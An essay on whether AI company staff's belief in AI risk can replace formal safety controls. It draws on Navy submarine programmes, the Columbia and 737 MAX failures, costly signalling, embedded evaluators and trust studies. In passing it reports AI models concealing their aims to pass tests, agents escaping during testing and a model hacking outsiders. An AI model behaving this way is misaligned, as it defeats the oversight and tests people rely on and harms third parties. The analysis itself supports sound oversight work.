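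Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", such as weld records, test results and the signature of the person who did the work. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the work, Sullivan testified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Even if an excellent welder deeply fears losing another submarine like the Thresher, a weld with no record does not count as safe. This rule is nearly the opposite of the claim that staff belief can substitute for formal controls.

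SUBSAFE audits the evidence for each submarine before it goes to sea, and it separately audits the organizations that do the work, including the headquarters that runs the programme. During certification, the programme manager presents the evidence, the technical authority decides whether it meets the requirements, and the safety office checks that everyone has followed the rules. Any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved. The technical authority and the safety office therefore have an independent stop authority, which NASA lacked before Challenger.

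The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21 between 1963 and 2026. SUBSAFE probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the early submarines were primitive and many other things improved. Sullivan also said the evidence pointed to a cause of Scorpion's loss that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. Still, the drop is very large, and comparing the same navy before and after a change is more informative than looking only at an organization that is already safe.

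SUBSAFE began to decay after about 20 years. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The memory of the 129 deaths on Thresher evidently hadn't been enough to keep people strict. Audits helped reveal the problem, and the Navy set up the independent safety office in 1985 to strengthen the audits. It also requires annual training in which staff watch a film about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The training keeps staff afraid of an accident, but the Navy does not accept their fear as evidence that the work is sound.

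### What the Columbia investigators learned from the Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, compares NASA's shuttle programme with two US Navy programmes that managed similar dangers, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE.

| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | Shuttle programme before Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of technical requirements | Headquarters engineers | A technical authority separate from the programme manager | The shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety |
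| Exceptions to requirements | Affected sections must review them | Rare, and programme managers cannot grant them alone | Easier to obtain |
| Dissent | Managers ask for it | The certifying official hears it before approval | Had difficulty rising through the hierarchy |
| Lessons from accidents | Regular seminar on Challenger | Annual training on Thresher | No systematic use of past accidents to teach new engineers |

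Naval Reactors apparently made more systematic use of the Challenger accident than NASA did. It had taught its seminar on the accident to more than 5,000 people since 1996. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003, three months after the loss of Columbia.

NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that NASA's safety culture did not match this description. Safety staff had said little, and managers had accepted foam damage without enough engineering evidence. Permission to stop an operation did not help much when people lacked the independence or information to use it.

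However, the board did not think that NASA simply needed more rules. It criticized managers for following cumbersome procedures while neglecting the basic question of whether the shuttle was safe. Its main recommendation was to have an independent technical authority set the safety requirements and decide when to waive them, because programme managers also have to worry about cost and schedule.

Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, explained the reasoning at a congressional hearing. SpaceNews reported that he expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months and did not want safety to "rely upon the intervention of management" when it did. AI companies that become more careful after an incident face the same problem. Their leaders may be sincere and still have less time for safety a year later.

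The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no schedule to meet. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This suggests that independent checks reduce failures, but the two groups of rockets may also have differed in design age and testing budget.

### How shared values and strict procedures work together

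In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which ran hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their main examples included aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes on a crowded deck, often only a minute or so apart, and many of the sailors are very young. The Navy has written procedures for almost every step. Orders pass down through the ranks on a quiet day, but when the deck gets busy, people defer to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known case on USS Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers diverted the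 planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, then publicly praised the sailor.

Air traffic controllers work similarly. They follow exact rules about how far apart aircraft must stay, but when one controller has too much traffic, others come over to help watch for trouble without waiting for an order.

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick explained in 1987 how people in such organizations could be both disciplined and flexible. If training gives everyone the same assumptions about what matters, managers can let them make urgent decisions on their own and still expect consistent results. The Columbia board agreed that a high-reliability organization needs to be able to use central control at some times and local decisions at others.

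High-reliability research provides the best evidence that shared values contribute something rules can't, since nobody could write a rule for every object that might end up on a flight deck. But the sailor who reported the tool worked in an organization that counted its tools, had a procedure for diverting aircraft and gave junior people formal authority to stop a landing. The research therefore supports the idea that belief makes controls work better, but offers little support for letting a company with strong belief have fewer controls.

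### Critics of high-reliability research

The Berkeley researchers mostly chose organizations that already had good safety records. They could describe what these organizations had in common, but couldn't tell whether dangerous organizations did the same things. If nine out of ten safe organizations encourage dissent, and nine out of ten unsafe ones say they do too, we can't use this to tell them apart. NASA's claim that anyone could stop an operation makes this a realistic worry.

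La Porte himself called organizational culture a "slippery concept" in a history volume published by NASA. Researchers can easily call a culture strong after a long run without accidents and complacent after a disaster, even if staff behaved much the same in both cases.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on a harder case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US military had never had an accidental nuclear war or detonation, so its control of nuclear weapons looked like strong evidence for high reliability theory. But Sagan searched its records and found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off.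 An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Everyone in this story took the danger seriously, and the alarm that nearly launched the fighters was a safety measure. Sagan's findings fit better with normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex and tightly connected systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding new connections. The Columbia board accepted part of this argument and warned NASA against blind faith in redundant warning systems.

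Sagan also argued that strong loyalty can lead an organization's members to hide mistakes to protect its reputation. His arguments raise problems for both culture and controls. An AI company that relies on devoted staff should not assume that they will report embarrassing failures, and one that adds a new alarm should check what other effects it might have.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and three co-authors made a different criticism in 2009, arguing that the high-reliability researchers had confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system can be dangerous even when every part is reliable. They also pointed out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have more slack than the theory suggests. A carrier can usually suspend flying in peacetime, and controllers keep planes far enough apart to allow time to correct mistakes.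 Local decisions are riskier when the people making them can't see their effects on the whole system.

The loss of the submarine Thresher illustrates the difference between reliability and safety. Naval Reactors does not count it as a reactor accident, but the reactor's shutdown left the submarine without the power it needed to surface.

In 2014 the Navy discovered that senior enlisted sailors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing the answers to a qualification exam for at least seven years. The Navy implicated 78 people and expelled at least 34. Many of them were instructors, whose job was to pass the programme's standards on to new operators. Careful selection and years of talk about personal responsibility had not prevented the cheating.

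The cheating scandal was as much a failure of formal controls as of culture, because the exam was a written requirement and people had found a way to make it meaningless. The cheating ended when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. The control depended on that sailor's honesty, but the written requirement also gave the sailor a definite violation to report. Operators who had cheated also had to qualify again at their next post, so the exam was not the only check that kept unprepared people from operating a reactor.

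### Why AI companies can't simply copy the Navy

Naval Reactors has been improving its technical standards since the 1950s. By 2003, those standards drew on more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience. AI companies' frameworks for catastrophic risk date only from 2023, and they would need frequent revision even if nobody were in a hurry, because researchers are still learning how to recognize a dangerous model.

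An AI model is also much harder to inspect than a weld. Inspectors know what a good weld looks like, and a weld is equally strong whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic has warned investors that its models sometimes conceal their aims, and a model that does so could pass a test and still behave dangerously afterwards.

Kroll and colleagues argue that even an accurate test may measure the wrong thing. A benchmark score describes only the model, but the whole system also includes the model's tools, its users and the company running it. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that one of the aircraft's subsystems had already worked well in a military tanker, but the subsystem behaved differently in the new aircraft, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, an AI model that was safe as a chatbot might be dangerous as an agent with access to other computers.

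Naval Reactors and OpenAI also differ in how quickly danger can develop. The Navy's reactors are inherently stable and can cope with sudden changes without immediate action from the crew, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped within days when testing resumed in July 2026. A rule that refers disputes to the director works only if the director can settle them before the danger develops.

AI companies do have one advantage over shipyards. They can copy a model, run the same test on it thousands of times, and keep a complete record of what happened, whereas the Navy can't repeatedly test the same submarine to destruction to find out which joint fails first.

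Competition makes the Navy's system harder for AI companies to copy. Naval Reactors has no American rival that could take its customers while it waits for another test. It did face military pressure, since the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for most of the program's history. Rickover's team took its first submarine, USS Nautilus, to sea in less than seven years. Strict technical control can coexist with rapid progress, at least when the government pays and the people in charge of safety don't lose money by waiting.

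The immaturity of AI testing is not a good reason to rely on staff belief instead. When Thresher was lost in 1963, ultrasonic inspection was new and the Navy didn't know exactly what had destroyed the submarine. The Navy still immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and kept limits on each one until it was independently recertified.

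## Whether outsiders can verify a company's safety culture

The Navy could recertify its submarines after the loss of Thresher because an inspector can examine a weld and record the result. A regulator who wanted to relax an AI company's rules because its staff fear AI would have to assess their convictions instead. Outsiders can only hear what employees say, and anyone can say that AI is terrifying. If a company could get lighter rules that way, its managers would have a reason to hire people who sound worried and coach everyone else to sound the same. Employees' statements would then become less reliable evidence of their beliefs as regulators relied on them more.

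Belief can also change faster than a regulator can check it. If a company doubles its headcount in a year and nobody leaves, half the people working there in December joined after the survey its regulator ran in January. Those who answered may have changed their minds since.

### What a costly act can prove

Expensive actions are better evidence than statements. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a qualification can tell an employer something about an applicant even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting. A costly signal from a company works in the same way, provided that

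cost to a sincere company < benefit of being trusted < cost to an insincere company.

Suppose that two companies, one sincere about safety and one not, could each delay a model for extra safety tests. Both would lose the same sales, but the sincere company also values the reduction in danger, so its net loss from the delay is smaller. Say this loss is 80 for the sincere company and 130 for the insincere one, and being trusted is worth 100 to either. The sincere company gains 20 by delaying, while the insincere one would lose 30 and so doesn't delay. An outsider who sees a delay can therefore conclude that the company is sincere.

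Now suppose the delay brings good publicity, which cuts the insincere company's cost of delaying from 130 to 90. It now gains 10 by delaying, so both companies delay and the outsider can't tell from the delay which one is sincere.

A regulator could also make the signal unreliable by rewarding it. If trusted companies got lighter rules worth another 50, the benefit of being trusted would rise to 150, and the insincere company would pay the original 130. This is a serious problem for the substitution claim, because an insincere company will spend more on looking sincere if that lets it escape more formal controls.

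### Anthropic's record as evidence

In their October 2026 exchange, Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei each listed things Anthropic had done, and Mowshowitz summarized both lists. Four of Calvin's nine complaints were about speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for removing its pause commitment and for a separate compliance framework that contains no binding limits on how it uses its models internally.

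The remaining complaints were about what Anthropic had told other people, including its remark about safety from second place. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, it had blamed misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It had also shared a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Amodei replied that the four complaints about speed concerned ordinary business from before his call to pace AI development. He defended the changes to Anthropic's policies as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He then listed acts that had lost the company money or political support. The table shows the main ones, with a guess at what an insincere company might have gained by doing the same.

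| Act | Cost to Anthropic | Possible gain to an insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political risk while AI regulation was unpopular | Rules that it already largely followed |
| Strict filters against biological weapons | Customers whose harmless work the filters block | Less blame after an attack |
| Holding back Mythos | Four months of sales | A reputation for having an unusually powerful model |
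| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A very large customer | Goodwill among staff and the public |
| Supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese companies | Customers in a large market | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Goodwill shortly before it sold shares |

Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's decisions. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but believes other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms seems the strongest signal, because the loss was large and nobody could be sure beforehand that goodwill would make up for it. Support for export controls is the weakest, since any American company might want its Chinese rivals to have fewer chips.

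Calvin's list has a similar weakness. A sincere company that believed it had to stay ahead of reckless rivals would also buy computing power and design chips, so these actions are evidence of Anthropic's strategy rather than its motives. The letter to Congress is more troubling because legislators depend on a company's own account when its models misbehave, and an insincere company would want to play such incidents down.

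Even conclusive proof that a company is sincere would not prove that it is competent. If sincere companies handle a new hazard safely 70% of the time, an outsider who is certain that a company is sincere should be only 70% confident that it will handle the hazard safely. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which are on Amodei's list, may well be a costly signal, but the company left them off its contractors' exchanges for 11 months.

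### How trust replaced checking at Boeing

Aviation regulators once had much better reasons to trust Boeing than anyone has to trust an AI company. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus. Modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. The software originally acted only in rare, steep climbs. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable.

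The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of generally successful collaboration had made trust a substitute for independent verification. When some of the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the certification process, their managers overruled them.

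The FAA had some reason to delegate, because it has far fewer engineers than the industry it regulates and American airliners had become extremely safe under the same system. But a regulator that stops checking no longer collects the evidence that might show its trust is misplaced.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Congressional investigators obtained the survey only after the 737 MAX crashes.

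In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In 2025 it let Boeing share the work again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This is a more sensible way to extend trust, because the FAA's inspectors still regularly inspect the aircraft themselves.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Most AI companies have never had a regulator's inspector on site. Amodei's September plan for embedded evaluators was meant to fill some of this gap. These outside assessors, with access similar to an employee's, would check whether a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its models during training.

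Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The company also named the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It said evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR's team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

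METR's right to publish has grown quickly. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require redactions.

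METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

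Anthropic's reason is fair, especially for anyone who worries about a race. But readers can't check the reasoning themselves, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent and knows enough to judge the reasoning.

METR's conclusions suggest that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out the second finding, because it questioned a judgement Anthropic had made in its own favour.

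The blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), before the arrangement began, that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of METR's staff under the rules for financial auditors. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but receives free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

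Gyges' point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has no power to stop a model, and Anthropic could end its access. Ending access would bring the company bad publicity, so the arrangement has some value, but at present METR can only describe what it finds.

The number of evaluators also limits how much they can learn about culture. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks and included about 15 staff interviews, which concerned the speed of research. If METR instead asked 15 randomly chosen employees whether managers had punished anyone for raising a safety concern, and 2% of staff had seen this happen, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 15 had (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74). Evaluators could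 do better by concentrating on the teams closest to a release, or by tracing what happened to every written objection from the past year.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each covering a different subject.

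Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects details of all four.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, data and monitoring records |
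| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI did not have to do even this much. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI.

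Apollo Research can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule makes sense for technical claims, since an employee may misremember how a model was trained, but it works poorly for studying culture. If several engineers told Apollo they were afraid to delay a release, Apollo couldn't publish that without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof, which would be hard to find because such fear is rarely recorded.

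Even so, assessors working inside a company can see things that they would miss by testing from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Assessors can check these without knowing what anyone privately believes. For example, logs showing that a team stopped work after a midnight alarm would be good evidence of a careful culture.

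### Regulators who supervise culture

Some regulators already examine how people behave inside the companies they oversee. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, has supervised behaviour and culture at financial institutions since 2011. It started because the 2008 crisis had convinced it that supervisors could miss the reasons for bad decisions if they looked only at capital ratios and written procedures. Its team for this work includes organizational psychologists.

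Supervisors assessing a board's culture read board documents, survey staff, interview directors and sit in on board meetings. They might notice that a chief executive always speaks first, or that directors voice their doubts only in private. They then look for the group habits and assumptions behind this behaviour, discuss their findings with the board and later check what has changed. Directors can easily say that they welcome challenge, so the supervisors watch what happens when somebody disagrees. People may behave better with a supervisor in the room, which is one reason to compare the meeting with earlier minutes and private interviews.

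Supervision of bank culture is probably the closest existing model for supervising culture at an AI company, but it gives little support to the claim that staff belief can substitute for formal controls. A Dutch bank with an admirable board must still hold the legal minimum of capital. Supervisors can demand extra capital from a badly governed bank, so culture has some influence on the requirement, but only above that minimum. Findings about individual banks are also generally confidential, so citizens have to trust the supervisor.

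The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on safety culture in 2011. It defines a good safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals, and lists nine traits, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The statement isn't a regulation, so the NRC can't penalize a plant just for falling short of it. Instead, inspectors consider whether weaknesses in culture contributed to the concrete faults they find. If a plant's performance gets bad enough, the NRC can call for an independent assessment of its culture.

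The NRC had begun to look at safety culture more closely because of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and had let it postpone the inspection that revealed the damage. NRC inspectors who worked at the plant had missed the hole, so a few evaluators at an AI company could easily miss something less visible, especially if they expected to find careful people.

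### What California and the EU require

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what companies write down and report, which avoids having to judge what staff believe. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, uses outside assessors and ensures that staff carry out its procedures. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

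SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which slightly discourages insincerity. But it doesn't require an outside audit, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in as revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

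The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and let independent outside evaluators test it. Developers can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

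The Code also asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and suggests several signs of one. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risk should be independent enough to do so without bias. Anonymous surveys should find that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and managers should act on the reports they receive.

These are sensible things to look for because they concern how people behave at work rather than how frightened they are. But the company runs the survey and has an interest in the answer. The AI Office could ask for the exact questions and the response rate, or have an outside organization run the survey. The Office would then have to act on a bad result. Boeing's employees reported undue pressure in 2016, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX the following year.

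## Which controls belief can lighten and which it cannot

A company may know its staff well enough to decide which internal checks they need, even if it can't prove its culture to a regulator. It probably wouldn't make a conscientious tester who is frightened of AI risk log every hour of work. Whether it could also drop a test of the model depends on whether stronger belief makes the test less valuable (so the two are substitutes) or more valuable (so they are complements).

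Suppose staff miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and an outside reviewer would catch 90% of the flaws they miss. Adding the reviewer cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 2%, a gain of 18 percentage points. If stronger belief in AI risk halved the share of flaws staff miss, the reviewer would cut the chance from 10% to 1%, a gain of only 9 points. In this case belief and outside review are substitutes, because stronger belief reduces the benefit of adding the reviewer.

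But staff also affect how well the reviewer works. Suppose indifferent staff hand over only the files the reviewer asks for, so the reviewer catches just three in ten of the flaws they miss. The gain is then 6 points, from 20% to 14%. With worried staff, who volunteer their doubts, the gain is still 9 points, so belief makes review more valuable and the two are complements. Even when they are substitutes, a gain of 9 points may be worth far more than the review costs, so a company can't drop a control just because belief has made it less valuable.

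### Why the aim matters

Puranam and Vanneste, in *Trust and Governance*, modelled a manager deciding how much formal control to use with a business partner. In their formula,

benefit = *f*(*C*) + *g*(*T*) + *λf*(*C*)*g*(*T*),

where *C* is the amount of control, *T* is trust, and *λ* measures how much each adds to the other's value. In a simple example, the benefit is *C* + *T* + *CT* and control costs *C*²/2. The right amount of control then depends on what the manager is trying to achieve.

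| Trust | Control needed for a fixed benefit of 5 | Control that gives the best result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

When trust doubles, a manager who wants only to reach the fixed target can halve the amount of control. A manager who wants the best result should instead add control, because each unit now achieves more. Because trust and control never directly lower each other's value in the model, more trust justifies less control for the second manager only if control erodes trust, and erodes it more when trust starts higher.

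A regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk could use the first line of reasoning to require lighter controls from a careful company. But the regulator would have to measure the risk well enough to know the company was below the limit, and nobody can yet do that for catastrophic risk from AI.

### What studies of trust and contracts found

Most of the evidence comes from business relationships. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed managers who bought information services from other companies. The managers tended to combine more customized contracts with closer working relationships, and this combination was associated with better results. Zenger explained in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* that specifying as much as possible in a contract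 leaves less to take on trust, which makes trust easier to build.

Cao and Lumineau (2015), in *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance*, pooled 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organizations. Relationships with more contractual control tended to have more trust. Contracts, trust and shared norms jointly improved performance and reduced opportunism, which Cao and Lumineau took as strong evidence that the three complement each other. The link between contracts and trust varied with the institutional environment and with the type and length of the relationship.

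*Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018) is a closer match for an AI company because most of its 120 samples concerned control within a single organization. It compared clan control, rules about how to work, and targets for results. Clan control correlated most strongly with performance (0.32), followed by rules (0.26) and targets (0.24). This study, too, concluded that the controls are complements.

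However, they inferred this because organizations that used more of one control tended to use more of the others, and each control was associated with better performance. Both patterns would also appear if well-run organizations simply used more of every control, even if no control changed the value of another. Cao and Lumineau used the same method, so the two large reviews are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

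Two studies that directly tested how trust or informal control interacts with formal control agree about targets but disagree about rules for how to do the work. Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, examined 335 outsourcing ventures and found that trust substituted for written expectations about both goals and activities. Tiwana (2010), in *Systems Development Ambidexterity*, studied 120 outsourced software projects and found that informal control made formal targets less useful but process rules more useful. The agreement about targets fits Besley and Ghatak's argument that motivated staff need smaller bonuses.

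The relationship can also change over time. Wang and Zhou (2018), in *The Dynamic Interplay of Contracts and Trust*, surveyed 250 buyer-supplier pairs in China twice. Pairs with more trust had more detailed contracts, but within a pair, high trust led to less use of contracts later. The finding doesn't show whether companies were wise to use contracts less. Wang and Zhou cite earlier research in which high trust made partners less vigilant, so colleagues at an AI company who trust one another might also let their checks lapse without anyone deciding to remove them.

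None of these results carries over directly to AI safety. Trust between firms mostly means confidence that the other side won't cheat, but AI staff who fear a catastrophe can be honest and still be wrong. The studies also measured satisfaction or performance, not rare disasters. Still, the results give a company good reason to consider its controls one at a time.

### Two checks by the same people

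Many safeguards rely on redundancy, with a second check to catch what the first one misses. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that redundancy can fail through a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

Suppose each of two checks fails 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. If half of each check's failures come from a shared cause, that cause alone defeats both checks 5% of the time. Separate failures occasionally coincide as well, so the chance that both fail is about

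0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525, or just over 5%.

The second check then roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would still defeat all three 5% of the time. An outsider who failed twice as often as the insiders, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the risk to about 1%.

Nuclear engineers make a similar adjustment for human error. THERP, a standard method for estimating such errors, has five levels of dependence between one person's mistake and the next, according to Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The table applies THERP's equations to two checks that each fail 10% of the time.

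| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails if the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row describes an AI company, but colleagues who share a deadline, a stake in the share price and a theory of how models misbehave are unlikely to belong in the first row. Strong belief in AI risk could make each of them more careful and still leave their mistakes just as similar.

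When the NRC assesses a fault at a nuclear plant, it also raises its estimate of the chance that the same problem has affected the backup equipment. An AI company could do the same. If it found that a safety filter had been off for months because two teams misunderstood each other, it should check every other safeguard that depends on those teams.

### The controls one by one

The table sets out what belief adds to eight controls, what it can't supply, and what each control costs.

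| Control | What belief adds | What belief cannot supply | Cost of the control | Can belief lighten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed work rules | Sensible action where no rule applies | Coordination between teams | Slow work, and staff who follow the wording but not the purpose | Yes, where mistakes are small and easy to reverse |
| Routine monitoring | Care when no supervisor is looking | Notice of mistakes that staff don't know they have made | Lost goodwill and false alarms | For people, partly; for models, no |
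| Capability tests | Testers who search harder and doubt a convenient result | A measurement | Computing power and skilled work; narrow tests can become a ritual | No |
| Hold points | Honest evidence | A default of waiting | Delay, sometimes for a harmless model, and evidence written only to pass | No |
| Independent stop authority | Willingness to use it | Freedom from people who want to ship | Mistaken stops | No |
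| Protected dissent | A reason to speak up | Protection from retaliation, and a duty to answer | Time spent on weak objections, and formulaic replies | No |
| Limits on equity for those who judge safety | A wish to judge fairly | Removal of a bias that people can't see in themselves | Higher cash pay and fewer applicants | No |
| Outside audit | Staff who volunteer what they know | Judgement that doesn't share the staff's mistakes, and evidence for the public | Fees, delay, possible leaks and paperwork | Rarely |

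Detailed work rules are the best candidates for lightening. In the new product development studies that Sihag and Rijsdijk pooled, the correlation with performance was only 0.11 for rules, with a margin of error that included zero, and 0.34 for clan control. Frontier AI research is more like product development than like routine sales or software work, where rules did better. A company could reasonably let a team choose how to organize its experiments, as long as someone else would catch a serious mistake before it did harm.

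The experiments on the hidden costs of control suggest that monitoring people can reduce goodwill. *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau's study of 102 disputes between firms, found that contract clauses designed to control the other side lowered trust in its goodwill but raised trust in its competence. Both findings concern the control of people, so they give a company little reason to stop monitoring its models.

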